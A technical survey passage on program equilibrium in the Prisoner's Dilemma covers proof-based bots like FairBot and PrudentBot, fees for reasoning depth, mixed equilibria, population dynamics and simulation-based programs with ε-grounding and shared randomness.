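Critch and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. The programs are mirror images, but the rules of a proof system need not be symmetric in the letters C and D, so a proof about cooperation might be shorter than the corresponding proof about defection.

Duclaux and colleagues remove this obstacle with a proof system in which the two actions are interchangeable. The system adds to Peano Arithmetic a symbol for each action and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof, which has the same length because length is measured by the number of symbols.

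The outcome follows in three steps:

1. DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD searches for a proof that DUPOC defects. Exchanging the actions turns one statement into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
2. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. But DUPOC would then have found a proof of something false, which is impossible.
3. Both searches therefore fail. DUPOC defects and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0.

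This holds for every k, however small. It settles the conjecture for this proof system, but the argument would not carry over to one that treats the two actions differently.

Duclaux and colleagues checked all their results, including the bounded version of Löb's theorem, in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Critch and colleagues had assumed that E(n) is at most a fixed multiple of n, but Duclaux and colleagues instead rely on a weaker polynomial limit, which they prove. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove. Lean verifies proofs about the programs' behavior without running the programs. Duclaux and colleagues consider the proof searches impractical to run.

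### Proving that a search fails

Duclaux and colleagues studied the 78 pairings of twelve programs but could not settle all of them in Lean, because nine depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

The difficulty arises when a program cooperates only because its own proof search has failed. CupodTrollBot, for example, searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC its search fails, so it cooperates. But to prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates, DUPOC has to show, in at most k characters, that a search through all proofs of up to k characters finds nothing.

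A proof of what a program will do can be too long for a search limited to k characters. For example, a program could search for a proof of at most k characters that it will defect, cooperate if it finds one, and defect otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof would be wrong. So no such proof exists, and the program defects.

It is unknown whether DUPOC cooperates with CupodTrollBot. A contradiction in the proof system would make anything provable, so to prove that the search fails, DUPOC must also prove that the system contains no proof of a contradiction up to about k characters long. Logicians know that a proof of this must be at least some small power of k characters long, but not whether one of about k characters exists. If none exists, DUPOC defects. If DUPOC can find a proof within its cap, both programs cooperate.

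The same question determines whether a capped PrudentBot works. Critch and colleagues had asked whether such a program exists. Duclaux and colleagues define one, but its second condition requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. If the opponent is DUPOC or another PrudentBot, this means proving that its search fails. The uncapped PrudentBot could use PA+1 for this, but according to Duclaux and colleagues, a stronger system does not help when the problem is the length of the proof. The outcomes for large k are:

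| PrudentBot's opponent | If the proof fits within the cap | If it does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | PrudentBot defects, CooperateBot cooperates | The same |
| DUPOC | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| PrudentBot | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| CUPOD | Both defect | PrudentBot defects, CUPOD cooperates |

If the proofs do not fit, the capped PrudentBot defects against all fourteen programs that Duclaux and colleagues tested it on, including itself.

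### Steps below the limit are free

A cap on proof length determines whether a check succeeds, but it gives players no reason to prefer a program that takes fewer steps. Suppose Column submits DUPOC with a cap above the threshold. Row gets 2 by submitting either DUPOC or CooperateBot. DUPOC's search may take a trillion more steps than CooperateBot without lowering Row's payoff.

This tie appears in the equilibria that Duclaux and colleagues calculated for a set of eight programs. They used payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator. In one equilibrium, each player submits CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and DUPOC with probability 1/3. DefectBot would get 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DUPOC, for an average of 2, so a player gains nothing by switching to it.

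They also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. Assuming that the proofs in the open question do not fit within the length limit, all 1,000 simulations ended in full cooperation. CooperateBot survived alongside DUPOC in 962 of them, because the two programs earned the same once the defectors were gone, so neither displaced the other.

Any charge for the search, even one that matters only when payoffs are equal, would break the tie between DUPOC and CooperateBot. Row would switch to CooperateBot, and Column would then do better with DefectBot. A charge for states broke up pairs of grim triggers in the same way.

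PrudentBot gives players more reason to run a check, because it defects against CooperateBot. But a player could get the uncapped PrudentBot to cooperate by submitting a much quicker program that defects if the opponent's text is exactly DefectBot's and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues suggest studying populations of these programs with payoffs that include a penalty for PrudentBot's extra search, but do not do so. One way to include such a penalty is to reduce a player's payoff for each level of reasoning about the opponent.

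## A fee for modelling the opponent: cooperation survives only in mixtures (2018)

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked out the effects of such a penalty in 2018, after conversations with Critch and others. He found that cooperation survives almost intact, but only if players choose at random among several programs. He had assumed that mutual defection would be the only equilibrium left. He released the work as a first draft that still needed careful checking.

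### What players pay for

Players in Garrabrant's model choose from a class of programs that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent chooses its action based on which statements about its opponent are provable. These statements can concern how the opponent acts against the modal agent itself or against simpler modal agents. Proofs can be of any length. CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot are all modal agents.

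Each player pays a fee m for each level of their program's depth. Depth measures how many claims about proofs sit inside one another.

- CooperateBot and DefectBot ask nothing about the opponent, so their depth is 0.
- FairBot asks whether PA proves that the opponent cooperates. Its depth is 1.
- PrudentBot has a depth of 2 because it also looks for a proof in PA+1. Proving a statement in PA+1 amounts to proving in PA that the statement holds unless PA contains a contradiction. "PA contains a contradiction" is itself a claim about proofs, so one such claim sits inside another.

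The table gives the payoff of the player who submits the program on the left, before the fee.

| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | m |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2m |

### Every cooperative pair unravels

Suppose Column's program is fixed and Row knows which one it is. For a small fee, Row's best replies are as follows:

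- Against FairBot, Row does best with CooperateBot. Nobody can get more than 2 from FairBot, and CooperateBot gets 2 without a fee.
- Against CooperateBot, Row does best with DefectBot, which gets 3 without a fee. PrudentBot also gets 3 but costs 2m.
- Against PrudentBot, Row does best with FairBot, which gets 2 − m. PrudentBot gets 2 − 2m, and CooperateBot gets 0.
- Against DefectBot, Row does best with DefectBot.

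Two PrudentBots are therefore not an equilibrium, because either player would switch to FairBot. The other player would then switch to CooperateBot, and the first player would respond by switching to DefectBot. If each player submits a single program, mutual defection is the only equilibrium among these four programs, however small the fee is.

Garrabrant believes this is true for all modal agents, but did not prove it. It would follow if every agent of depth n that cooperates with another agent of depth n also cooperated with some agent of depth n − 1. The other player could then switch to the shallower agent and save m. Nobody appears to have published a proof or a counterexample since.

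### Three programs in balance

The players can still cooperate if they choose their programs at random. Suppose Column submits CooperateBot with probability c, FairBot with probability f and PrudentBot with probability p, and never submits DefectBot. Row's expected payoffs, after the fee, are:

- CooperateBot: 2c + 2f, which equals 2 − 2p
- FairBot: 2 − m
- PrudentBot: 3c + 2f + 2p − 2m, which equals 2 + c − 2m

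Row will mix the three programs only if they have the same expected payoff. CooperateBot and FairBot have equal payoffs if 2p = m, so Column must play PrudentBot with probability p = m/2. FairBot and PrudentBot have equal payoffs if Column plays CooperateBot with probability c = m. Column plays FairBot with the remaining probability, 1 − 3m/2. If both players use this mixture, each gets 2 − m on average, the same as when both play FairBot.

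With a fee of 0.1, the players submit CooperateBot 10% of the time, FairBot 85% and PrudentBot 5%. Each player gets 1.9 on average. A player who switched to DefectBot would get 3 from the CooperateBots and 1 from the rest, for an average of 1.2.

The three programs in the mixture earn the same on average, and FairBot loses nothing to either of the others. CooperateBot's fee is 0.1 lower than FairBot's, but it loses 2 units whenever it meets PrudentBot, which happens 5% of the time. PrudentBot's fee is 0.1 higher than FairBot's, but it gains an extra unit whenever it meets CooperateBot, which happens 10% of the time.

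Both players cooperate in every pairing except CooperateBot against PrudentBot, which occurs with probability m². At a fee of 0.1, they both cooperate 99% of the time. Each player loses 0.1 compared with cooperation without a fee, of which 0.095 is the average fee and 0.005 comes from defections.

DefectBot gets 1 + 2m against the mixture, so the mixture is an equilibrium only as long as this is at most the 2 − m that each player gets from it, which requires m to be at most 1/3. When m is 1/3, the players submit CooperateBot a third of the time, and each gets about 1.67.

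Oddly, using depth only to break ties between equal payoffs hurts cooperation more than charging a small fee for depth. A player would mix programs of different depths only if their payoffs were equal, but the tie-break then makes the player strictly prefer the shallower one. The balance above is therefore impossible, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium among the four programs. With a fee, however small, a small difference in payoff can make up for a difference in depth.

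Like Fortnow's lottery, the mixture also requires randomising to be free. If randomising lowered a player's payoff, the player would submit just one of the three programs, since all three give the same expected payoff.

### Why no other program does better

The players could also submit other modal agents. Garrabrant argues that none of them gets more than 2 − m against the mixture.

CooperateBot and DefectBot are the only programs of depth 0. Before the fee, PrudentBot already gets the most any program can get from each of the three programs (3 from CooperateBot and 2 from the others), so no other program of depth 2 or more can beat it. A program of depth 1 has the same fee as FairBot, so to beat FairBot it would have to defect against CooperateBot and still get FairBot to cooperate.

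A PrudentBot that uses PA for both of its searches has a depth of only 1 and defects against CooperateBot. But it also defects against FairBot, because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. At a fee of 0.1, it averages only 1.1.

Garrabrant's proof that every such attempt fails runs as follows:

1. Suppose X is a program of depth 1 that defects against CooperateBot, and that PA proves X cooperates with FairBot. PA+1 can then prove that X treats the two differently.
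2. If PA+1 contained a contradiction, PA would be able to prove that PA contains one. A contradictory PA has a proof of everything, including that FairBot's opponent cooperates, so PA would be able to prove that FairBot cooperates with everyone, just like CooperateBot.
3. X depends only on what PA can prove about its opponent, so X would then treat FairBot and CooperateBot alike. PA+1 can follow this reasoning.
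4. From steps 1 and 3, PA+1 could prove that PA+1 contains no contradiction. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so X does not exist.

Barasz and colleagues had proved a narrower version for programs that check only how the opponent plays against them. If PA proves that such a program cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates, and PA can prove that too. The program's check therefore gives the same result for FairBot as for CooperateBot, so it cooperates with both. Garrabrant's argument also covers programs that check how the opponent plays against third parties, as long as the programs doing the checking have depth 1.

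### The other equilibria

Garrabrant found two more equilibria, both bad, with an average payoff of 1. In one, both players submit DefectBot. In the other, each submits FairBot with probability m and DefectBot otherwise, and the extra unit of payoff that FairBot gets against other FairBots exactly covers its fee on average.

He showed that there are no other equilibria among the four programs if m is below 1/4. The main step is to show that no player will mix CooperateBot with DefectBot. The two give the same payoff only if the opponent submits FairBot exactly half the time, and PrudentBot then gives at least 1/2 − 2m more than either.

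This argument fails above 1/4, where a reader of Garrabrant's draft proposed an equilibrium that uses all four programs. Calculating the payoffs confirms that it is an equilibrium. The same equations give another equilibrium, without PrudentBot, that neither Garrabrant nor the reader mentioned. The table lists the equilibria in which both players use the same mixture.

| DefectBot | CooperateBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Average payoff | Range of m |
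|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Any |
| 1 − m | 0 | m | 0 | 1 | Up to 1/2 |
| 0 | m | 1 − 3m/2 | m/2 | 2 − m | Up to 1/3 |
| 1 − 3m | m | 1/2 | 2m − 1/2 | 1 + 2m | 1/4 to 1/3 |
| m | 1/2 − m | 1/2 | 0 | 2 − 2m | 1/4 to 1/2 |

At a fee of 0.3, the last three rows give the players 1.7, 1.6 and 1.4. The reader had not shown that the four-program mixture survives when players may submit other modal agents, but Garrabrant's argument also applies to that mixture and to the last row.

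Some cooperation therefore remains possible after the best mixture breaks down at a fee of 1/3. At a fee of 0.4, the players can still submit FairBot 50% of the time, DefectBot 40% and CooperateBot 10%, for an expected payoff of 1.2 each. Above a fee of 1/2, only mutual defection is left.

*Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) reports a similar limit in a model where players cannot read each other's programs. Before acting, each player can make a free, non-binding announcement that they intend to cooperate. A strategy that depends on the other player's announcement carries a reasoning cost. If this cost is high, only unconditional cooperators and defectors remain viable, and in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma the defectors always earn more.

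### Growing populations

In a mixed equilibrium, players have little reason to choose the right probabilities, since all three programs earn the same payoff. Garrabrant therefore also treated the mixture as a population, in which the number of copies of each program grows in proportion to its average payoff. He simulated this but did not release his code, so his results are informal checks.

A population of DefectBots is stable because a few FairBots among them lose more in fees than they gain from each other. In a population of only these two programs, FairBots spread once their share exceeds m, so a smaller fee lowers the share they need.

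The cooperative mixture is unstable. Garrabrant saw small deviations from it spiral slowly outwards in his simulations, but had no proof. A standard calculation proves that a small deviation from the equilibrium shares oscillates and grows at a rate of m²/4. With a fee of 0.1, it grows by about a fifth with each full oscillation.

For small fees, nearly every starting population that included all four programs ended up in a large cycle:

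1. Almost all the programs are FairBots. CooperateBots do slightly better because they pay no fee, and their share slowly rises.
2. Once CooperateBots make up more than m of the population, PrudentBots do better than FairBots and multiply.
3. The PrudentBots drive out the CooperateBots, and then have nothing to gain from their extra fee.
4. FairBots take over again.

The population spends most of its time in the first stage, and DefectBots shrink to a very small share. Players therefore cooperate most of the time even though the population never settles.

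This depends on an infinitely divisible population, in which a program can become extremely rare without disappearing. In a finite population, the last PrudentBot could die out during the long first stage. CooperateBots would then replace the FairBots unchecked, and DefectBots would replace the CooperateBots.

Garrabrant tried a second model in which newcomers join one at a time, each permanently becoming the program that does best against the existing population. Unless there were very few FairBots and PrudentBots at the start, no newcomer ever became a DefectBot. DefectBot beats PrudentBot only if FairBots and PrudentBots together make up less than 2m of the population, or 20% when the fee m is 0.1. CooperateBot beats PrudentBot only if FairBots alone make up more than 1 − 2m, or 80%. Newcomers therefore stop checking their opponents only when nearly everyone else checks, so the share of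 checkers never falls low enough for a newcomer to become a DefectBot.

### If PrudentBot does not work

Garrabrant's programs can use proofs of any length. With a limit on proof length, it remains unknown whether PrudentBot can cooperate with anyone.

If it cannot, the cooperative equilibrium in the last row of the table remains. PrudentBot no longer upsets this mixture at low fees, so the equilibrium now exists for any m below 1/2. With a fee of 0.1, the players submit FairBot 50% of the time, CooperateBot 40% and DefectBot 10%, and each gets 1.8. CooperateBot saves the fee of 0.1 but loses one unit compared with FairBot whenever it meets a DefectBot, which happens 10% of the time. DefectBots therefore offset the saving, as PrudentBots did before.

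This equilibrium is much more fragile in a growing population. Deviations from it grow at a rate of m/4, faster than before, and there are no PrudentBots to bring the population back. From nearly any starting mixture of the three programs, the population ends up with only DefectBots.

The fee causes the collapse. CooperateBot and DUPOC coexisted without one in the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, but with a fee, CooperateBot's share of the population would keep growing at DUPOC's expense until defection became advantageous again.

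### Which checks notice a missing check

In Fortnow's game, unlike Garrabrant's, two players can cooperate with certainty, even though each gives up some payoff to run a check that always passes. This difference does not depend on whether computation incurs a discount or a flat fee. Under Fortnow's discount, a player facing FairBot would also do better with CooperateBot, which gets the same payoff of 2 with less delay. Conversely, if CliqueBot carried a flat fee, two CliqueBots would remain an equilibrium for any fee below 1, because a player who dropped the check would get at most 1.

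The outcome depends on whether the opponent's program reacts when a player drops the check. Suppose Column's program stays the same and Row considers a cheaper one.

| What Column's program tests | Cheaper program Row might submit | Does Column's program react? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Row's text is identical (CliqueBot) | Any program with a different text | Yes, it defects |
| How Row's program acts against Column's (FairBot) | CooperateBot instead of FairBot | No |
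| The same, and how Row's program acts against DefectBot (PrudentBot) | CooperateBot instead of FairBot | Yes, it defects |
| The same as PrudentBot | FairBot instead of PrudentBot | No |

CliqueBot reacts when its opponent deletes a check, because the deletion changes the opponent's program text. FairBot only tests what the opponent will do against it, and since CooperateBot and FairBot both cooperate, the missing check does not change its response. Deleting a punishment state in a repeated game similarly makes no difference.

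PrudentBot detects whether its opponent checks before cooperating by testing how that opponent would act against DefectBot. FairBot would defect and CooperateBot would cooperate, so the test tells them apart. But it requires another level of depth, and PrudentBot does not test whether its opponent does the same. A player can therefore submit FairBot instead and save m.

A program Q could also test how its opponent treats CooperateBot, since FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and PrudentBot defects. Q would cooperate only with opponents that both cooperate with Q and defect against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues note that one can prove in PA+2 that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, where PA+2 adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 contains no contradiction. A Q that searches for this proof in PA+2 would have a depth of 3. It would cooperate with PrudentBot and defect against FairBot.

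But two copies of Q would defect against each other. If Q's proof system contained a contradiction, Q would cooperate with CooperateBot, because it would then find a proof of anything. Proving that Q defects against CooperateBot therefore requires proving that Q's proof system is consistent, which is impossible within that system. Moving Q to a stronger system doesn't help, since the other copy would then use it too. The best Q can do is cooperate with a shallower program, which fits Garrabrant's conjecture.

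Barasz and colleagues state that if two modal agents act differently against some third modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with one of the two and defects against the other. No modal agent can treat two programs differently if they provably behave the same against every opponent. CliqueBot can, so it is not a modal agent.

Behavioural checks are meant to be insensitive in this way. FairBot checks only whether its opponent will cooperate with it, so it ignores the trivial differences in wording that make CliqueBots defect against each other. It also ignores a missing check that would not have changed its opponent's action.

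In a podcast interview, AXRP's *49* (2026), Oesterheld points out that nobody has turned this kind of robustness into a formal equilibrium concept. A Nash equilibrium compares only the payoffs from switching programs, so it does not account for CliqueBot's rigidity. By that standard, CliqueBot looks better than FairBot when there is a fee, although two players who wrote their programs independently would be very unlikely to submit the same text.

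Players could also test for only part of the opponent's program text. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, took part in a tournament that required short programs and disqualified those that ran too long. Many entrants submitted programs that looked for a string meaning "I will cooperate with you". Such a test is quick and still works if the rest of the program changes, but a program can contain the string and defect anyway. Oesterheld recalls that the winner of an earlier tournament, held around 2014, did something like this.

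### Should the fee depend on the opponent?

Garrabrant's fee depends only on the player's own program, so FairBot's fee is m whether it faces CooperateBot or another FairBot. A reader objected that the fee should grow with the opponent's complexity, because proving that CooperateBot cooperates should be easier than proving the same about a program that is itself searching for proofs. The reader suggested basing the fee on the length of the proof or the time it takes to find and check it.

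The objection is sound. Critch also notes that CooperateBot is so simple that a very short proof shows it cooperates. But a lower fee for modelling simple opponents makes little difference to the cooperative mixture. Suppose modelling CooperateBot is free, while the fee for modelling FairBot or PrudentBot is still m per level.

1. FairBot now gets 2 − m(1 − c), because it pays only when its opponent is not CooperateBot. PrudentBot gets 2 + c − 2m(1 − c).
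2. These are equal if c = m / (1 + m).
3. CooperateBot still gets 2 − 2p, so p must be half of c.

At a fee of 0.1, the mixture is 9.1% CooperateBot, 86.4% FairBot and 4.5% PrudentBot, and the payoff rises from 1.9 to about 1.91. The mixture now survives fees of up to 1/2 instead of 1/3. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium if each player submits a single program, because CooperateBot remains the best reply to FairBot.

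A fee for the time actually spent could do more damage, because a failed search may take much longer than a successful one. When PrudentBot meets CooperateBot, it looks for a proof that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. None exists, so with a length limit PrudentBot would have to check every proof up to that limit. If that cost more than the one extra unit PrudentBot gets from CooperateBot, no player would submit PrudentBot, and the mixture would no longer be an equilibrium.

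PrudentBot could avoid this by searching at the same time for a proof that CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. That proof is short, and once PrudentBot finds it, it can stop the other search. This works for opponents as simple as CooperateBot. If an opponent runs a long search of its own, a proof of what it does may be long whether it cooperates or defects.

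## Simulating the opponent: running time and time-outs (2019 to 2026)

The time a proof search takes is hard to predict, so Garrabrant's fee for search depth only roughly approximates a fee for time. When programs run each other instead, one can count the runs and charge for each. Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot, published in 2019, is the simplest such program.

### Cooperating outright with a small probability

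The program has two branches:

```
1  with probability ε:
2      play C
3  otherwise:
4      play opponent_program(my_text)
```

Without the first two lines, two copies would run each other forever. If both players submit the full program, Row's program usually runs a copy of Column's, which usually runs a copy of Row's, and so on until some copy cooperates without running another. Every earlier copy in the chain then repeats that action, so Row's program cooperates however long the chain was. Column's program starts its own chain and cooperates for the same reason.

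The probability that a chain has more than n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls towards 0 as n grows, so the program halts with probability 1. With ε = 0.01, the chance of more than 1,000 runs is about 1 in 23,000.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, two copies are an equilibrium if ε is at most ½:

1. Suppose Column submits some other program, which cooperates with probability p when it faces Row's. It also cooperates with probability p when Row's program runs it, because it receives the same text either way.
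2. Row's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p.
3. Column's payoff is 1 − p + 2(ε + (1 − ε)p), which equals 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.
4. If ε is at most ½, this is highest at p = 1, where Column gets 2. Column gets the same by submitting the agreed program.

The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. It is ⅔ for the payoffs in Oesterheld's 2022 note, which are 4, 3, 1 and 0. Oesterheld also allows the two players to choose different values of ε. One of them may choose 0, since the other player's program still ends the chain of simulations.

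The average number of runs, A, is 1/ε. There is always one run, and with probability 1 − ε another chain just like the first follows, so A = 1 + (1 − ε)A. Choosing a smaller ε therefore reduces what a player gives away to defectors but increases the running time.

| ε | Average runs against a copy | DefectBot's payoff against the program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 |
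| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.002 |

Against DefectBot itself, the program needs at most two runs. DUPOC, by contrast, is at its slowest against DefectBot.

In the AXRP interview, Filan called the long chains wasteful, because the programs go back and forth without producing new information. Oesterheld largely agreed. He suggested that a clever compiler could first analyse both programs, determine that the chain will end in cooperation and that every copy will repeat it, and skip the runs. Like an identity check, this relies on recognising a familiar kind of opponent, but if the program fails to recognise one, it can still run the opponent in the ordinary way and loses only time.

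### A price for each run

Oesterheld's equilibrium assumes running time is free. Suppose instead that a player pays a price c for every run their program sets off, including nested runs. The consequences follow from the program's definition.

Against a copy of itself, the program sets off 1/ε − 1 further runs on average, so its player gets 2 − c(1/ε − 1). With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.001, that is about 1.90. CooperateBot gets 2 against the same opponent and pays nothing, since ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or runs CooperateBot and copies its move. So two copies of ε-grounded FairBot are not an equilibrium at any positive price, or under a tie-break that favours faster programs. Cooperation then unravels as it does for FairBot, although players who mix the program with CooperateBot and DefectBot can still cooperate most of the time if the price is low.

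Oesterheld mentions a possible fix, which he regards as something of a trick. The program could first check whether the opponent ever reads the program's source code, and defect if it does not. CooperateBot would fail this test. But an opponent that reads one character and cooperates regardless would pass, and it would still use much less computation time than a chain of simulations.

He also describes a version in which the players, rather than the programs, toss the coins. The level 0 program is CooperateBot, and each higher level cooperates if the opponent cooperates with the level below it. Each player picks a level at random, with higher levels less likely. Any two levels cooperate with each other after a fixed number of runs.

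The ladder gives players a reason to cooperate with CooperateBot. If Row's program defects against level 0, Row gains one unit whenever Column has submitted level 0. But level 1 runs Row's program against level 0 and defects if that program defects, so Row loses two units whenever Column has submitted level 1. If each level is 1 − ε times as likely as the one below, defecting against level 0 lowers Row's expected payoff whenever ε is below ½. A price on runs also destroys the ladder. Every level earns 2, so each player would choose level 0 to avoid paying for runs, and the other player could then safely defect.

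If running time discounts the payoff, the average number of runs is not enough to work out the loss. Suppose each run multiplies the payoff by γ, slightly below 1. The number of runs N is geometric, meaning that N = n has probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹, and the expected factor is

E[γᴺ] = εγ / (1 − (1 − ε)γ).

When γ is close to 1, this factor is roughly ε / (ε + 1 − γ). With 1,000 steps per run and Fortnow's δ of 1 − 10⁻¹², 1 − γ is 10⁻⁹. At ε = 0.01 the players lose about 2 × 10⁻⁷ of a unit. At ε = 10⁻⁹ the factor is ½, so cooperation is worth no more than immediate defection. The loss is tiny at ordinary values of ε, but a player can avoid nearly all of it by switching to CooperateBot, so the pair is not an equilibrium under discounting either.

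### More than one opponent

Cooper and colleagues show why the obvious extension to three players fails. In that extension, each program runs both opponents with probability 1 − ε and punishes if either defects. Each program therefore starts 2(1 − ε) runs on average, each of those starts 2(1 − ε) more, and if ε is below ½ the runs multiply faster than they end.

The program may then never halt. If h is the probability that a run halts, then h = ε + (1 − ε)h², because a run either halts at once, with probability ε, or needs both of its simulations to halt. The value of h is the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε), so at ε = 0.01 the program halts only about 1% of the time.

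Running one opponent chosen at random avoids the explosion. Cooper and colleagues find that this is enough in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player can punish everyone at once by defecting. In other games, the punisher has to know who defected first. In one of their examples, player 1 can take 3 units from player 2 and give them to player 3, or the reverse. If player 1's program runs player 2's and gets a defection, player 2's program may have been punishing player 3, so player 1 could punish the wrong player.

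Their solution is to fix the depth of the simulations before starting any. All the programs receive the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each one then does the following:

```
1  T = how many numbers come before the first one below ε
2  for each earlier step t = 0, 1, ..., T - 1:
3      run every player's program on a shortened sequence that puts it on step t
4  play the action that my policy prescribes after this history
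```

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.52, 0.87, 0.31, 0.04. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so every program is on step 3. If a program removes the first three numbers and passes on the rest, the programs it simulates start with 0.04, so they are on step 0 and act at once. Removing two numbers puts them on step 1, and removing one puts them on step 2. Every simulation is on a lower step than the program that started it, so the process must end.

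The result is an imaginary repeated game in which the random sequence determines which round is real. A policy can be any strategy for a repeated game, including grim trigger. A shortened random sequence looks like any other, so a program cannot use it to tell whether it is being simulated and behave well only then.

Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs with any number of players. If ε is small enough, an equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players can reach with a shared coin and that give each player more than their mixed minimax payoff. This range can be wider than Tennenholtz's because of the shared coin.

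How small ε must be depends on what the players stand to lose. Suppose a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma with grim trigger averages v per round from the agreement. A player who defects gains one unit now and loses v − 1 in each later round, of which there are 1/ε − 1 on average. The agreement therefore holds if 1/ε, the average length of the imaginary game, is at least v/(v − 1). That is 2 rounds for mutual cooperation, 11 for a player who averages 1.1, and 101 for one who averages 1.01. As under Fortnow's discount, agreements that give a player a small share are the hardest to sustain when time has a price.

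A positive price per run breaks these equilibria too. A player can submit a program that works out its step from the random sequence and plays its part of the agreement without running the other programs. Its actions are the same as before, so the other programs do not punish it. Opening the imaginary game with a few defections, which restored cooperation for Rubinstein and Abreu's automata, would not help, because this program can play those defections too.

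The programs are less sensitive to wording than CliqueBot but depend on a shared convention. On AXRP, Oesterheld acknowledged that the link to repeated games requires everyone to use the same random numbers and the same ε. If the players' values of ε differ, the programs still halt, but their behaviour no longer matches an ordinary repeated game. The programs also have to punish anyone who uses private random numbers, because the others cannot predict that player's actions. This is awkward if a player has a legitimate reason to randomise in secret, such as choosing a password.

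### Without a shared random sequence

If each program has only its own random numbers, the imaginary games can differ. Row's program may simulate a history in which Alice defected, and so punish her, while Column's program simulates one in which everyone cooperated.

Cooper and colleagues show the damage with an example of three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer cannot stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9.

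Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability ¾, using a random number that gives the same decision at every step of her imaginary game. Each of the other programs then detects a defection with probability at most ¾, independently of the other and of what she actually does. If both respond to a detected defection by hiring a lawyer, they both hire one with probability 9/16. Pirate 1 gets 9 in that case and 13 on average otherwise, or 10.75 overall. If they respond by defecting, she gets about 10.66. Both are more than the 10 she gets from full cooperation, which is therefore not an equilibrium.

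The limit applies to a much wider class of programs. Cooper and colleagues define simulationist programs, which may use the other players' programs only by running them against each other or against further simulationist programs. Without shared randomness, these programs cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates if they do not use endless loops as a punishment, whereas Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can.

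The shared sequence is unnecessary in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action, because it then makes no difference whether the punishers act together. In these games, the folk theorem holds for all payoffs that players can produce by randomising separately and that exceed the punishment payoffs. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is such a game, because an opponent's cooperation always adds 2 units to a player's payoff and the player's own defection always adds 1.

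Players could also generate a shared sequence themselves from random strings in their programs, combined as in Fortnow's lottery. But a finite string allows only finitely many sequences, so there is a highest possible step. A program on that step cannot be in a simulation, so it could safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that finding this step would take too much computation to be worthwhile, but leave the question open.

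Running more simulations can sometimes replace shared randomness. In one of their examples, player 1 can keep 3 dollars or send them to player 2, which doubles them. Player 2 then either returns 4 and keeps 2, or keeps all 6. Player 2 submits a program that always returns 4, and player 1's program simulates it twice and sends the money only if it returns 4 both times. If player 2's program instead kept all 6 with probability q, player 2 would get an average of (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than 2. With a single simulation, the average would be (1 − q)(2 + 4q), which is 2.25 at q = ¼. At any positive price per run, though, player 1 would drop both simulations, because player 2's program always returns 4 anyway.

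### When the average running time is infinite

The step-based programs always halt, but they can take a very long time. With two players, a program on step T runs both programs at every earlier step, and each of those runs starts runs of its own. This adds up to 3ᵀ − 1 runs, or 59,048 on step 10. If ε is 0.1, each step is 0.9 times as likely as the one before but takes about three times as many runs, so the average number of runs is infinite.

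Cooper and colleagues prove that if at least two players choose an ε below ½, every program in the game has infinite expected running time, except those that always act immediately. This result applies to their step-based programs but not to Oesterheld's original program, which needs 1/ε runs on average.

Most of the runs are duplicates. In a two-player game, each step has only two different runs, so a program that stores its results needs 20 runs on step 10. With storage, the expected running time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε, as long as the policy is quick to compute.

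Cooper and colleagues attach no charge to running time. The harm to the players from an infinite average running time would depend on the kind of charge. With a fee per step, however small, the expected payoff is minus infinity. Under Fortnow's discount, a very long computation can at worst reduce the payoff to 0. The programs also have a probability ε of being on step 0, where they act at once, so the expected payoff from mutual cooperation is at least about 2ε. The table assumes two players who cooperate and 1,000 steps per run.

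| Charge | Payoff at ε = 0.1 | Payoff at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Fee of 10⁻¹² per step, nothing stored | Minus infinity | Minus infinity |
| Discount with δ = 1 − 10⁻¹², nothing stored | 1.72 | 0.35 |
| Either charge, results stored | Almost 2 | Almost 2 |

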